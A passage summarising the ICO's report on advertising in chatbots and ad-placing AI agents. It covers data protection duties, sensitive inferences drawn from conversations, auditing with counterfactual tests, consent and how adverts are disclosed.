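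Advertising gives an assistant's provider a reason to use a user's profile for the benefit of someone other than the user. The ICO's report *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, examines adverts in chatbots and AI agents that buy and place adverts. Its central finding is that these technologies can change how companies need to apply their existing data protection duties, but do not create a new set of duties. A company stays responsible for personal data even when an agent runs its campaign.

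The report warns that systems may combine conversations with records of behaviour to infer things that people never stated and wouldn't expect a system to work out. Companies need to know what information their systems use and which inferences influence the choice of advert, including any about health, religion or other sensitive matters. If Agnieszka's remark about the clinic leads to an advert for kidney-friendly meals, the company can't excuse itself by saying that she never mentioned her kidneys.

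This will be hard to check. An older advertising system might store "kidney patient" in a field that an auditor can find, but a language model can use the conversation to select an advert without recording that inference. The counterfactual test would help, because an auditor could send the same conversation many times, with and without the mention of the clinic, and see whether the adverts change.

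The ICO expects greater automation to make it easier to pass people's choices, including withdrawn consent, to every company involved in an advert. People also need to recognise an advert in a chat and understand how their prompts, earlier conversations or inferred interests may have affected it. This seems especially important when a recommendation and an advert can appear in the same friendly paragraph.

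The ICO also sees possible privacy benefits, since some new designs involve fewer intermediaries or use less detailed data. It says these benefits are not automatic, and that companies need evidence of what their suppliers do with data instead of relying on labels and contracts. The report applies existing law and sets no new rules, but the ICO will use the findings in the code of practice it is preparing on AI and automated decisions.
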